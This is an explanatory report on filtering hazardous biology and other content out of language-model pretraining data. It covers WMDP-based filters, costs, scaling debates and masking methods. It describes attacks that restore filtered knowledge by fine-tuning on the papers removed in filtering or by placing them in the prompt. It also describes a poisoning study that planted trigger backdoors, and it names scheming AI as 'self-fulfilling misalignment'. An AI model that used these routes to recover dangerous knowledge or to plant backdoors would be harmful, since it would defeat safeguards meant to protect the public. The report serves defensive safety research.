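The count of operations leaves out work on ordinary processors, such as searching for blocklist terms, and time that chips spend waiting for data. At the speed the chips reached in training, the 80 H100s could have done all of the filter's arithmetic in under two hours, so they must have been idle or working inefficiently for most of the run. Teams pay for rented chips by the hour, so the 18% figure is a better guide to what they would spend. At an assumed $3 an hour, the filtering run would cost about $8,600 and one training run about $47,000. A team could reduce the filtering cost by searching for terms on cheaper machines and renting H100s only for the classifier.

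Filtering's share of total compute also depends on model size. Filtering a corpus takes the same compute for any model trained on it, while training compute grows with the number of parameters. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text with the same efficiency would need about 2,300 H100-hours, less than the filtering run took. Filtering therefore takes up more of the budget for models that small teams can afford to train, unless they reuse a corpus that someone else has filtered.

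The project cost far more than the filter because measuring the filter's effect meant training several models. Those pretraining runs came under a computing contract worth $476,000. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips EleutherAI used to develop the filter. The team also had free use of the WMDP data, which had cost its makers more than $200,000. A team repeating the project on a subject without such data would also have to pay to obtain it.

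### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data with more science and instructions. The filtered models read some documents more than once to make up for those the filter had removed. In the annealing data for the "weak" filter, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. O'Brien later said this replacement prevented most of the loss of harmless biology knowledge.

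The team tested models on WMDP-Bio in two formats. The multiple-choice format used only the 868 hard-to-guess questions. The "cloze" format used 1,076 questions and never showed the model the four choices together. The team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

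| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist ("strong" filter) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist ("weak" filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
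| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The paper's headline claim of near-random performance is accurate only for the cloze format, where every filter brought the model within two points of chance. In the multiple-choice format, the filters removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The remaining margin might reflect knowledge that survived filtering, or an ability to eliminate implausible answers using general biology.

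The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter had removed exam questions, leaving the models less familiar with the format. To test this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them hardly changed.

It is harder to say which filter is best, because many of the differences among the four filtered models fall within the standard error, which is about 1.6 points for a score near 35% on 868 questions. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one but gained no clear advantage from doing so.

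The general tests were MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The weak filter barely changed the MMLU score, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model had a higher average than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, where it scored 54.1% and the unfiltered model scored 47.1%. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on the same test, so the result is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

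None of these tests measure how much the filter hurts people who use the model for virology. The team's separate biology test used high-school and college questions and left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics sections, which overlap with WMDP-Bio. Leaving them out avoids counting the filter's intended effect as damage, but it also leaves the model's knowledge of harmless virology untested.

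The models were also weak for their size. The team trained them for as long as the unfiltered model took to reach about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, where Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.4%. A stronger model might infer more from the clues that a filter leaves in the data.

### Restoring the knowledge by retraining

To test how easily an attacker could undo the filter, the team fine-tuned its models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The same attack soon undid circuit breaking, a method that changes a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on a chosen subject. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores rose but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's, even though the attack used the papers from which the questions came.

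O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance and distinguish it from tamper robustness. They expected that fine-tuning on enough good data would overcome the filtering, but hoped the extra effort would stop attackers with few resources. Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning. When the team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models gained no proxy knowledge, while circuit breaking lost its effect. This matters to developers whose users will adapt the model for their own work.

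The retraining used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 as many as each model's original training. At the efficiency of the original run, an attacker could process them in about nine H100-hours, for less than $30 at the price assumed above. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, given what WMDP cost to make.

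Their own experiments partly support this. When they retrained models on the filtered-out documents with the highest classifier scores, the models recovered less than they did from the same amount of text in the forget set. The expert-chosen papers that made the filter possible were therefore also the best material for undoing it. An attacker who obtained these papers would not have to assemble them, just as O'Brien's team did not. However, the papers are only a proxy, and a comparable collection of truly dangerous material should be harder to put together.

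Other researchers can repeat such tests on the same models. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, describes a collection of 18 models with intermediate checkpoints from training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used two of them to show how much a retraining test can depend on its technical details. The experiment rescaled some of each model's parameters without changing its answers, then retrained it for 293 steps. After the same retraining, the rescaled version of the strongly filtered model scored 8.7 points higher on WMDP-Bio questions than the original version, while the rescaled version of the unfiltered model scored 17.3 points lower than its original. An attacker could apply the kind of rescaling that helps before starting to retrain. Little recovery under one set of training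 settings therefore doesn't show that a model is hard to retrain.

Developers may be able to make retraining more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on a corpus with medical text filtered out and periodically adjusted the parameters to make the models worse at predicting such text. To make a one-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did more harm to the model's other abilities, although the trade-off improved with model size. The method still requires control of pretraining, and if the computation costs only tens of dollars, a 20-fold increase would not deter an attacker who already has the papers.

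O'Brien and colleagues had less success with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and added the results to the annealing data. This was no better overall than filtering alone, and it often raised WMDP-Bio scores. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

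### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. This test was easier than a real search, which might return the wrong paper or several that disagree, but it shows that filtering left the models' ability to read and use such a paper largely intact.

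Circuit breaking did help here. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. The two defenses were complementary, since filtering resisted retraining and circuit breaking resisted text in the prompt. But no defense or combination of defenses that the team tested worked when the models were first retrained and then given the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this weakness for a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of dual-use papers only when a vetted biologist is using it. This restriction doesn't work once the weights are public, because anyone can supply the papers.

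### O'Brien's reassessment

In the autumn of 2026 O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and that he feared companies were treating it as though it were. He based this on two attacks his team had already reported, retraining the model and putting the missing information in its prompt. He thinks a robust defense must also stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject when someone supplies the facts, and that this needs new science. He also thinks aggressive filtering might work for a while but will fail as models become more capable.

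He also thought the paper was too optimistic. Its experiments covered both attacks, but he felt it focused on what filtering could achieve when it should have stressed that an attacker could get around the filtering. In 2025 he had played down the danger from search tools because someone who could find the right papers could read them without a model's help. He changed his mind because of his own work, where AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously even though he knows how to program. Similarly, an attacker who already has the papers might gain a great deal from a model that can work through them.

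His argument drew mixed replies. One reader thought the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway. O'Brien pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro as a capable model, though its filtering had achieved little, a detail missing from headlines such as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reader doubted that the open-weight version would matter. Another had seen hardly any open-weight developers discuss filtering and asked which companies O'Brien meant. A third had become more optimistic about filtering and quoted a British member of parliament who had asked why models for narrow public-sector tasks need to learn about everything.

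O'Brien's team demonstrated both attacks in experiments, but the evidence for his forecast about more capable models is less clear. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues treat the effect of scale as an open question in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). They note that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering, and that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces in their training data. They also cite a finding that filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has explained that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had little effect on the company's models, and that a broader filter would probably remove too much useful science. Neither company has published enough detail to show whether the models inferred the missing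 information or the filters left too much in.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models provide some evidence in the other direction. Filtering tended to affect the larger models more, across a range of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But these models don't reason in words or search the web, so they can't be used to test O'Brien's main concern.

For a small team, how much his reassessment matters depends on the model. A narrow model with private weights and no search tool can still benefit from filtering, because its users cannot retrain it and the developer can screen what they paste in. A capable open-weight agent that can search the web has neither protection, so its developer can claim that filtering makes misuse somewhat harder, but not that the model is unable to help.

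### Where the project used expertise

The project's biological expertise came mainly from the WMDP data. Specialists had decided what counted as proxy knowledge, chosen the papers, and written the questions later used to test the models. The team could then leave most of the remaining biological work to language models. It used Llama to extract the terms, judge their relevance and label the web pages, and O'Brien and colleagues describe no review of the results by a biologist.

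Some of the work required other skills. Fine-tuning a classifier is routine, and the team has released its code. But processing hundreds of millions of documents on a cluster takes an experienced data engineer, and pretraining a model with billions of parameters takes people who have done it before. The team also needed evaluation experience to notice that models could guess many WMDP-Bio answers and to build tests that made guessing harder. A team that only wants to filter a smaller corpus could manage without pretraining specialists, but it would have no direct measure of the filter's effect.

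The lack of expert review shows most in what the project did not measure. A biologist could have read a sample of the web pages that Llama labeled, looked for hazardous documents that the blocklist let through, and judged how much useful virology the filter removed. Lowering WMDP-Bio scores did not require these checks, but they would matter more to a team that had to vouch for what its model does not know, or that wanted the model to keep some knowledge of virology.

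Another team can therefore reuse the method for biology fairly easily if it can get access to the WMDP papers. For a subject without a similar collection, the team would have to find specialists to sort some documents before it could extract any terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the filter with a smaller set of expert-chosen papers, so their results don't show whether a few hundred would be enough or thousands are needed.

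## What missed documents do to the trained model

Every hazardous document the filter misses goes into the training data, so a team needs to know roughly how many there are and how much a model could learn from them. They are hard to count because hazardous documents are so rare that a small random sample will often contain none. To measure their effect on a model, researchers have to run experiments that train on text with a known share of missed documents.

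### Estimating how many documents the filter missed

Suppose a filter keeps 95 million of the 100 million documents in a corpus, and a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen kept documents and finds nothing hazardous. If a fraction p of the kept documents were hazardous, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but that could still mean up to about 95,000 hazardous documents. To show with the same confidence that no more than 1,000 remained, the reviewer would have to read about 285,000 documents without finding a hazardous one.

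A language model could read that many documents for about $30 to $2,900 at the prices given earlier, not counting the policy and the output. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, someone would have to check 2,850 false alarms. Any hazardous documents the model missed would also make the filter look better than it is.

The reviewer can learn more from 3,000 documents by sampling separately from different bands of classifier scores. In this invented example, the reviewer reads 1,000 documents from each band.

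| Classifier score | Kept documents | Hazardous documents in a sample of 1,000 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 50 | 50,000 |
| Middle | 9 million | 2 | 18,000 |
| Near zero | 85 million | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 255,000 |

The filter missed an estimated 68,000 hazardous documents. At that rate, a purely random sample of 3,000 would contain about two on average, and about 12% of the time it would contain none. The estimate is weakest in the lowest band, where a sample of 1,000 with no hazardous documents only shows that the rate is probably below 0.3%. The classifier confidently misjudged any hazardous documents in that band, perhaps because they are in another language or describe a method in everyday words.

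A team can look for such blind spots by planting documents it knows to be hazardous in the corpus before running the filter. Each should have an identifier so that the team can remove the ones the filter misses before training. If the filter removes 190 of 200, its recall on documents of that kind is about 95%, give or take three points. The result applies only to the kinds of document the team planted, so a test with 200 journal articles would not measure recall on forum posts or badly scanned books. Documents written by a language model are a risky substitute for real ones, as Anthropic's comparison showed.

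A second labeler can find kinds of document that nobody thought to plant. Suppose a language model labels a large random sample of the original corpus, and a person confirms that 700 of the documents it flags are hazardous. If the filter had removed 630 of these, its recall would be about 90%. This estimate assumes that the filter and the language model make unrelated mistakes. If the sample contained another 300 hazardous documents that both missed, the filter would have caught only 63% of the thousand. A distilled classifier and the language model that labeled its training examples are a poor pair for this test because they miss the same kinds of document.

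Knowing how many documents a filter missed isn't enough to tell how they affect the model. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a training set with "0%" unsafe images is 0% unsafe only by the judgment of the filter that built it. A stricter second filter removed another 14.7% of the images, but the share of unsafe pictures the model produced fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. The images that the first filter missed apparently explained only a small part of the unsafe output. Text models may behave differently, and several groups have measured the effect of missed text directly.

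### Stories in two languages

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to train a model that knew English but not Spanish. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, into Spanish, which gave them 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could simulate a filter that missed an exact share of the Spanish. They then measured a 64-million-parameter model's loss on new Spanish stories. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a high Spanish loss meant the model had learned little Spanish.

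Data filtering lost its effect quickly. The model's loss on Spanish dropped sharply when the filter missed even a few percent of the Spanish stories, and it kept falling as the filter missed more.

This result does not apply directly to hazardous text. Spanish made up about 61% of the original corpus, so a filter that missed 1% of it still left about 7 million tokens, or 1.5% of the text the model trained on. If hazardous documents are 0.1% of a corpus and a filter misses a tenth of them, they make up only about 0.01% of the remaining text. The stories also repeat the same simple words and grammar, so almost any of them teaches useful Spanish. Hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts, so a missed paper on one virus may teach little about another.

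The comparison looks less reassuring in absolute terms. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.01% is 100 million tokens, far more than the 7 million tokens of Spanish. A later dispute about large models centers on whether the share or the amount of missed text matters more.

### Confining flagged text to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues proposed an alternative to deleting flagged text. Their method, selective gradient masking, lets the model learn from it but stores most of what it learns in a part of the model that the developer can erase. It builds on an earlier technique called gradient routing. A gradient is the set of adjustments to a model's parameters that would improve its prediction of a piece of text. The method works as follows:

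1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In the story experiment, this was one of the layer's 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into flagged documents, documents that are clearly harmless, and a remainder that trains the model normally.
3. When the model reads a flagged document, it uses all its parameters to make predictions, but training adjusts only the reserved ones.
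4. When it reads a clearly harmless document, the developer switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Missed documents end up in the remainder, where they can adjust any parameter. The method can still confine much of what the model learns from them to the reserved parameters, because those have already specialized in the subject and tend to absorb further text about it. When Shilov and colleagues turned off the masking and showed the model unlabeled Spanish, the reserved parameters received much larger adjustments, relative to their size, than the others. But the other parameters received adjustments of similar size from Spanish and English, so the size of the adjustments doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

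Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by comparing the masked model with ordinary models trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the masked model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. A conventional filter would have to catch more than 99.8% of the Spanish to match that result. In a separate test that varied both kinds of classifier error, masking removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all of it. Masking's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

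This made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the masked model finished training about as good at English as a model with ordinary filtering was after 80% of its training.

### Biology removed from Wikipedia

The second experiment used the mistakes of a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled the articles. A weak filter removed articles labeled biology, and a strict one also removed those labeled medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. Even the strict filter could miss biology passages in articles on other subjects, such as a chemist or a national park.

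The table converts losses into compute. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 95% less compute. A high penalty is therefore good in biology and bad in the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

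The filters had negative penalties because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of those steps on general text. Shilov and colleagues report the penalty from masking as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge from the model, but even the weak filter worked well. The strict filter removed only slightly more than the weak one and badly damaged the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. Masking also had little advantage when the models were retrained on biology. The weakly filtered model matched the unfiltered one after 85 million tokens of biology, and the strictly filtered and masked models did so after 92 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

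For this classifier, ordinary filtering was nearly as good as masking, which requires custom training code. Masking had a much clearer advantage in the story experiment, where the researchers could make the classifier as inaccurate as they wanted. Both experiments used models too small to give useful scores on WMDP, and loss may not reflect what a model can do. Shilov and colleagues also warn that much larger models may learn from the few examples a filter misses.

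### Removing words instead of documents

A filter can catch every document that meets its definition of hazardous and still leave hazardous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French even though OpenAI had trained it on English documents. Some of those documents quoted a sentence or two of French, which was enough for users to get basic French out of the model.

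Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the most closely related field. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In one version of token filtering, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In another, called loss masking, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them.

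At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Under the usual rule for matching model size to training data, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the two filtered models were comparable on medical text to unfiltered models with about 20 million and 330 million parameters. Because 20 million parameters is smaller than any model in the study's main series, the 7,000-fold figure appears to be extrapolated. It is better read as "thousands" than as a precise result.

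The difference was smaller on exam questions. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, although token filtering lowered scores further on one of them and on a third set of medical questions. Token filtering had a much stronger effect when the models answered health questions in their own words, and one token-filtered model explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

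Token filtering needs a classifier that labels every token. To get training labels, Rathi and Radford ran text through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Language models described each feature and sorted the descriptions, which left about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a medical token. The second rule let the classifier mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", rather than just "catheter".

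A much smaller classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large. The document classifier had a higher F1, at 0.941, but was the weaker filter. A team therefore cannot choose between the two approaches by comparing their classifiers' F1 scores.

### Noisy labels, lower thresholds and weak labels

When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their filter's decisions, as described earlier, they started from a token classifier that agreed with the original labels 89% of the time. If a is that accuracy and r is the share of decisions reversed, the new error rate is

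error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Reversing 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and reversing 10% raises it to about 19%. The first few extra errors did the most damage, and further errors did less and less.

Random reversals imperfectly simulate a bad classifier because they let through a little text from every part of medicine, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. If a classifier missed everything written in Portuguese, or everything about one disease, the trained model might learn that material well while its average medical loss stayed high.

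Rathi and Radford argue that a developer can make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, given enough scale. A low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and some of the harmless text, but a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. They tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at several thresholds. The more aggressive filters eventually gave a better balance between forgetting medicine and keeping other knowledge, but they also made the models less capable in general.

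This evidence doesn't fully support the argument, because it comes from varying the threshold of the best classifier, not a bad one. A bad classifier may give some hazardous text a score close to zero, and no reasonable threshold would remove that text. The argument also assumes that the developer can keep scaling up, which a small team usually cannot do.

Their results on weak labels are more encouraging. Few teams could build token labels with a sparse autoencoder, so Rathi and Radford also gave every token the label that Claude Sonnet 4 had assigned to its sentence or document. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse at labeling tokens, and the resulting filters still worked, although they fell somewhat further behind as the models grew. A team that already has document labels can therefore train a token classifier without relabeling its data.

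The larger classifier trained on a weaker one's labels outperformed the weaker one only when it labeled tokens. One plausible reason is that a single document supplies hundreds of token labels, so individual mistakes are more likely to cancel out.

### Do larger models need more accurate filters?

Shilov and colleagues suggest that larger models need more accurate classifiers, while Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The two claims rest on different measurements, so they don't necessarily conflict.

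Shilov and colleagues showed that leakage under their own method fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but they did not measure how the effect of ordinary filtering changes with model size. For filtering, they relied on a study of poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

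If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, a filter would need higher recall on a larger corpus. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hazardous and a model needs 250 of them to learn something dangerous. A corpus of 100 million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones, so the filter would need a recall of more than 97.5%. A corpus of 2 billion contains 200,000, so the filter would need more than 99.875%.

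There are good reasons to doubt that knowledge works the same way. An attacker designed all 250 documents to teach the same simple link between a phrase and a response. Missed biology papers teach many different things, and nobody wrote them to be easy for a model to learn from. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In all these cases, the model mainly learned when to do something, not a new body of facts. Whether more complex behavior needs more examples remains an open question in their work. Their results are good evidence that a tiny share of the data can matter, but weak evidence about how many virology papers a model needs to learn virology.

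Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size. The gap between them widened with scale, mainly because the unfiltered models learned more medicine. The filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. A larger filtered model can therefore know more medicine than a smaller filtered one, even if it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Misuse risk depends on what the model knows, so the widening gap is only partly reassuring.

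Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might work out a dangerous ability from a few missed samples. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Scaling studies from later in 2026

The largest later study confirms the trend Rathi and Radford found with accurate labels. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the subjects removed from their training data, but stayed close to them on other subjects. The filtered models also became harder to retrain with a fixed amount of text. At the two largest sizes, each result comes from a single training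 run.

One explanation, from Roland and colleagues, is that a small model may gain mostly general language skill from virology papers, which it could also get from other text. A larger model has already learned general language well, so more of its gain is knowledge of virology, which a filtered model lacks.

They also tested missing labels, but only at 400 million parameters. With half the training text unlabeled, the filtered model was as good on the removed subjects as the unfiltered one had been after 85% of its training. A filter that misses half the documents therefore removes very little of the model's ability on those subjects. Their own method, which is related to gradient masking, gives each subject a separate removable module. It lowered that 85% to 60%, with slightly worse general performance, after they resized the modules for this test.

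Glarou and Jaggi provide some evidence for the opposing worry. They took models with filtering alone and measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each needed to match the unfiltered model on such papers. A model with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens, and one with just over a billion needed about 100,000, roughly the length of a short book. The pretraining corpus grew about ninefold between these sizes, but the amount of medical text needed to catch up did not grow.

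That amount is alarmingly small, but it probably overstates the danger from missed documents. Glarou and Jaggi fed the papers to the finished model all at once, using the settings that worked fastest, whereas missed documents are scattered among billions of other tokens. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning the style of medical papers, which the unfiltered model had seldom seen. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, and caution that their trends may not extend to larger models or to hazardous knowledge.

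None of these studies settles the dispute. Rathi and Radford's noise test comes closest because it covered several model sizes, but its largest model had 521 million parameters and the errors it tested were random. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists questions that still need experiments, including how much data it takes to teach a model a dangerous ability.

A decisive experiment would vary both model size and the share of unwanted documents that the filter misses. Researchers could train models from 500 million to more than 10 billion parameters, using a harmless stand-in subject at a realistic base rate. At each size, they would let through 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the unwanted documents. They would then compare each model with the perfectly filtered model of the same size, on both loss and capability tests. If the same miss rate did more harm in larger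 models, Shilov and colleagues would be right that larger models need better classifiers. If the harm stayed constant or shrank, a filter good enough for a small model would also be good enough for a large one. Some runs should use the documents that a real classifier misses, since these may form a coherent subject that a model can learn.

The dispute is less pressing for a small team than for a leading developer. If the team is pretraining a model with a billion parameters or fewer, these experiments cover models of that size. In that range, an accurate filter works well, but one that misses half the unwanted text barely works.

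### What a team with a mediocre classifier can do

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold, and sampling by score band lets the team estimate how many harmless documents this would remove. In the earlier example, removing the band just below the threshold would catch 50,000 of the estimated 68,000 missed documents, along with 950,000 harmless ones, or 19 for each hazardous document. Removing the middle band as well would catch the other 18,000 but also remove nearly another 9 million harmless documents, about 500 for each hazardous one. The first step would remove 1% of the corpus and the second another 9%. Neither would remove documents with scores near zero, so a team whose planted documents score that low needs better training examples rather than a lower threshold.

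How much the loss matters depends on how much other text the team has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, no existing quality filter is likely to beat training on unfiltered web pages. It studied filters for quality rather than safety, but the same reasoning probably applies to both, since a model with compute to spare can learn something even from poor text. Most small teams run out of compute long before they run out of English web pages, so they can replace what they remove. A team working in an underrepresented language, or with a specialized collection, doesn't have that spare text.

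Broadening the excluded subject harms the model more in some fields than in others. The strict Wikipedia filter improved general knowledge but set the model back by 67% of its compute in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, while removing hardly any more biology than the weak filter. That loss would be acceptable in a legal assistant but very harmful in a hospital assistant.

A team that controls its training code can lose less useful text by filtering tokens instead of documents, using the document labels it already has. It can then set a low filtering threshold without discarding a whole textbook because of one chapter. Gradient masking loses no documents and is most useful when the classifier has poor recall. But it adds about 5% to the cost of training, and before releasing the weights the team must erase the part of the model reserved for the knowledge it wanted to keep out.

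Most published versions of masking also require pretraining from scratch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead adds small removable modules to an existing model and keeps the original parameters fixed. It applies the technique to models with up to 32 billion parameters. In its reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors that supply the labels have systematic blind spots rather than random errors. Working from an existing model is closer to a small team's situation, but the method targets behavior picked up in later training and cannot remove what the original model already knows.

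A team with ordinary training code and little text to spare can have a stronger language model recheck the documents just below the threshold. Rechecking a million documents would cost between $100 and $10,000 at the earlier prices, plus the cost of the policy and the output. If the model flagged 90% of the hazardous documents and 5% of the harmless ones, the team would remove 45,000 hazardous documents and 47,500 harmless ones. Compared with dropping all million documents, this would keep about 900,000 harmless documents but leave 5,000 hazardous ones in the training data.

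## Removing text that shapes behavior

Developers who filter training data to change how a model tends to behave, rather than what it knows, mainly remove abusive language, text that complies with harmful requests, and writing about AI systems that deceive or rebel against people.

The argument for removal is that language models imitate what they read, and fine-tuning may only hide a bad habit. Text about AI raises a further worry because a model can act on a statement from its training data in a quite different setting. If most of what it has read about AI assistants shows them scheming, and a prompt then describes it as an AI assistant, it may scheme too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people a system is supposed to serve.

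### Toxic language

Early evidence showed that removing toxic text from training data can make models worse at recognizing toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on text filtered with Google's Perspective API. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognizing it, even after fine-tuning on labeled examples. The models that recognized it best were trained on text from which an inverse filter had removed the least toxic documents.

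The strictest filter discarded 39% of the C4 corpus and lowered scores on question answering by an average of 2.7%. The smaller dataset, which Longpre and colleagues suggest may explain this loss, can't be the whole explanation, since the inverse filter also removed data (8% of the corpus) but raised the average by 1.7%. Books may be part of the reason, since they had the most profane and sexual content of any source in the Pile but also scored well for quality.

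In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the makers of WMDP, asked whether toxic text might help a developer who plans to train the toxicity out later. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models on each mixture.

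Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. They treat each concept as a direction in the model's internal activity, written as a vector *v* of length one, and define the entanglement of concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

If a model's internal representation of toxicity overlaps heavily with that of a harmless concept, suppressing one also damages the other. In a toy model with only four internal dimensions, the representation of a rare kind of data overlapped less with others as its share of the training set grew. Simple classifiers applied to the language models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly better when the models had trained on 4chan.

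Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. "Steering" shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text, and preference training trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
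|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

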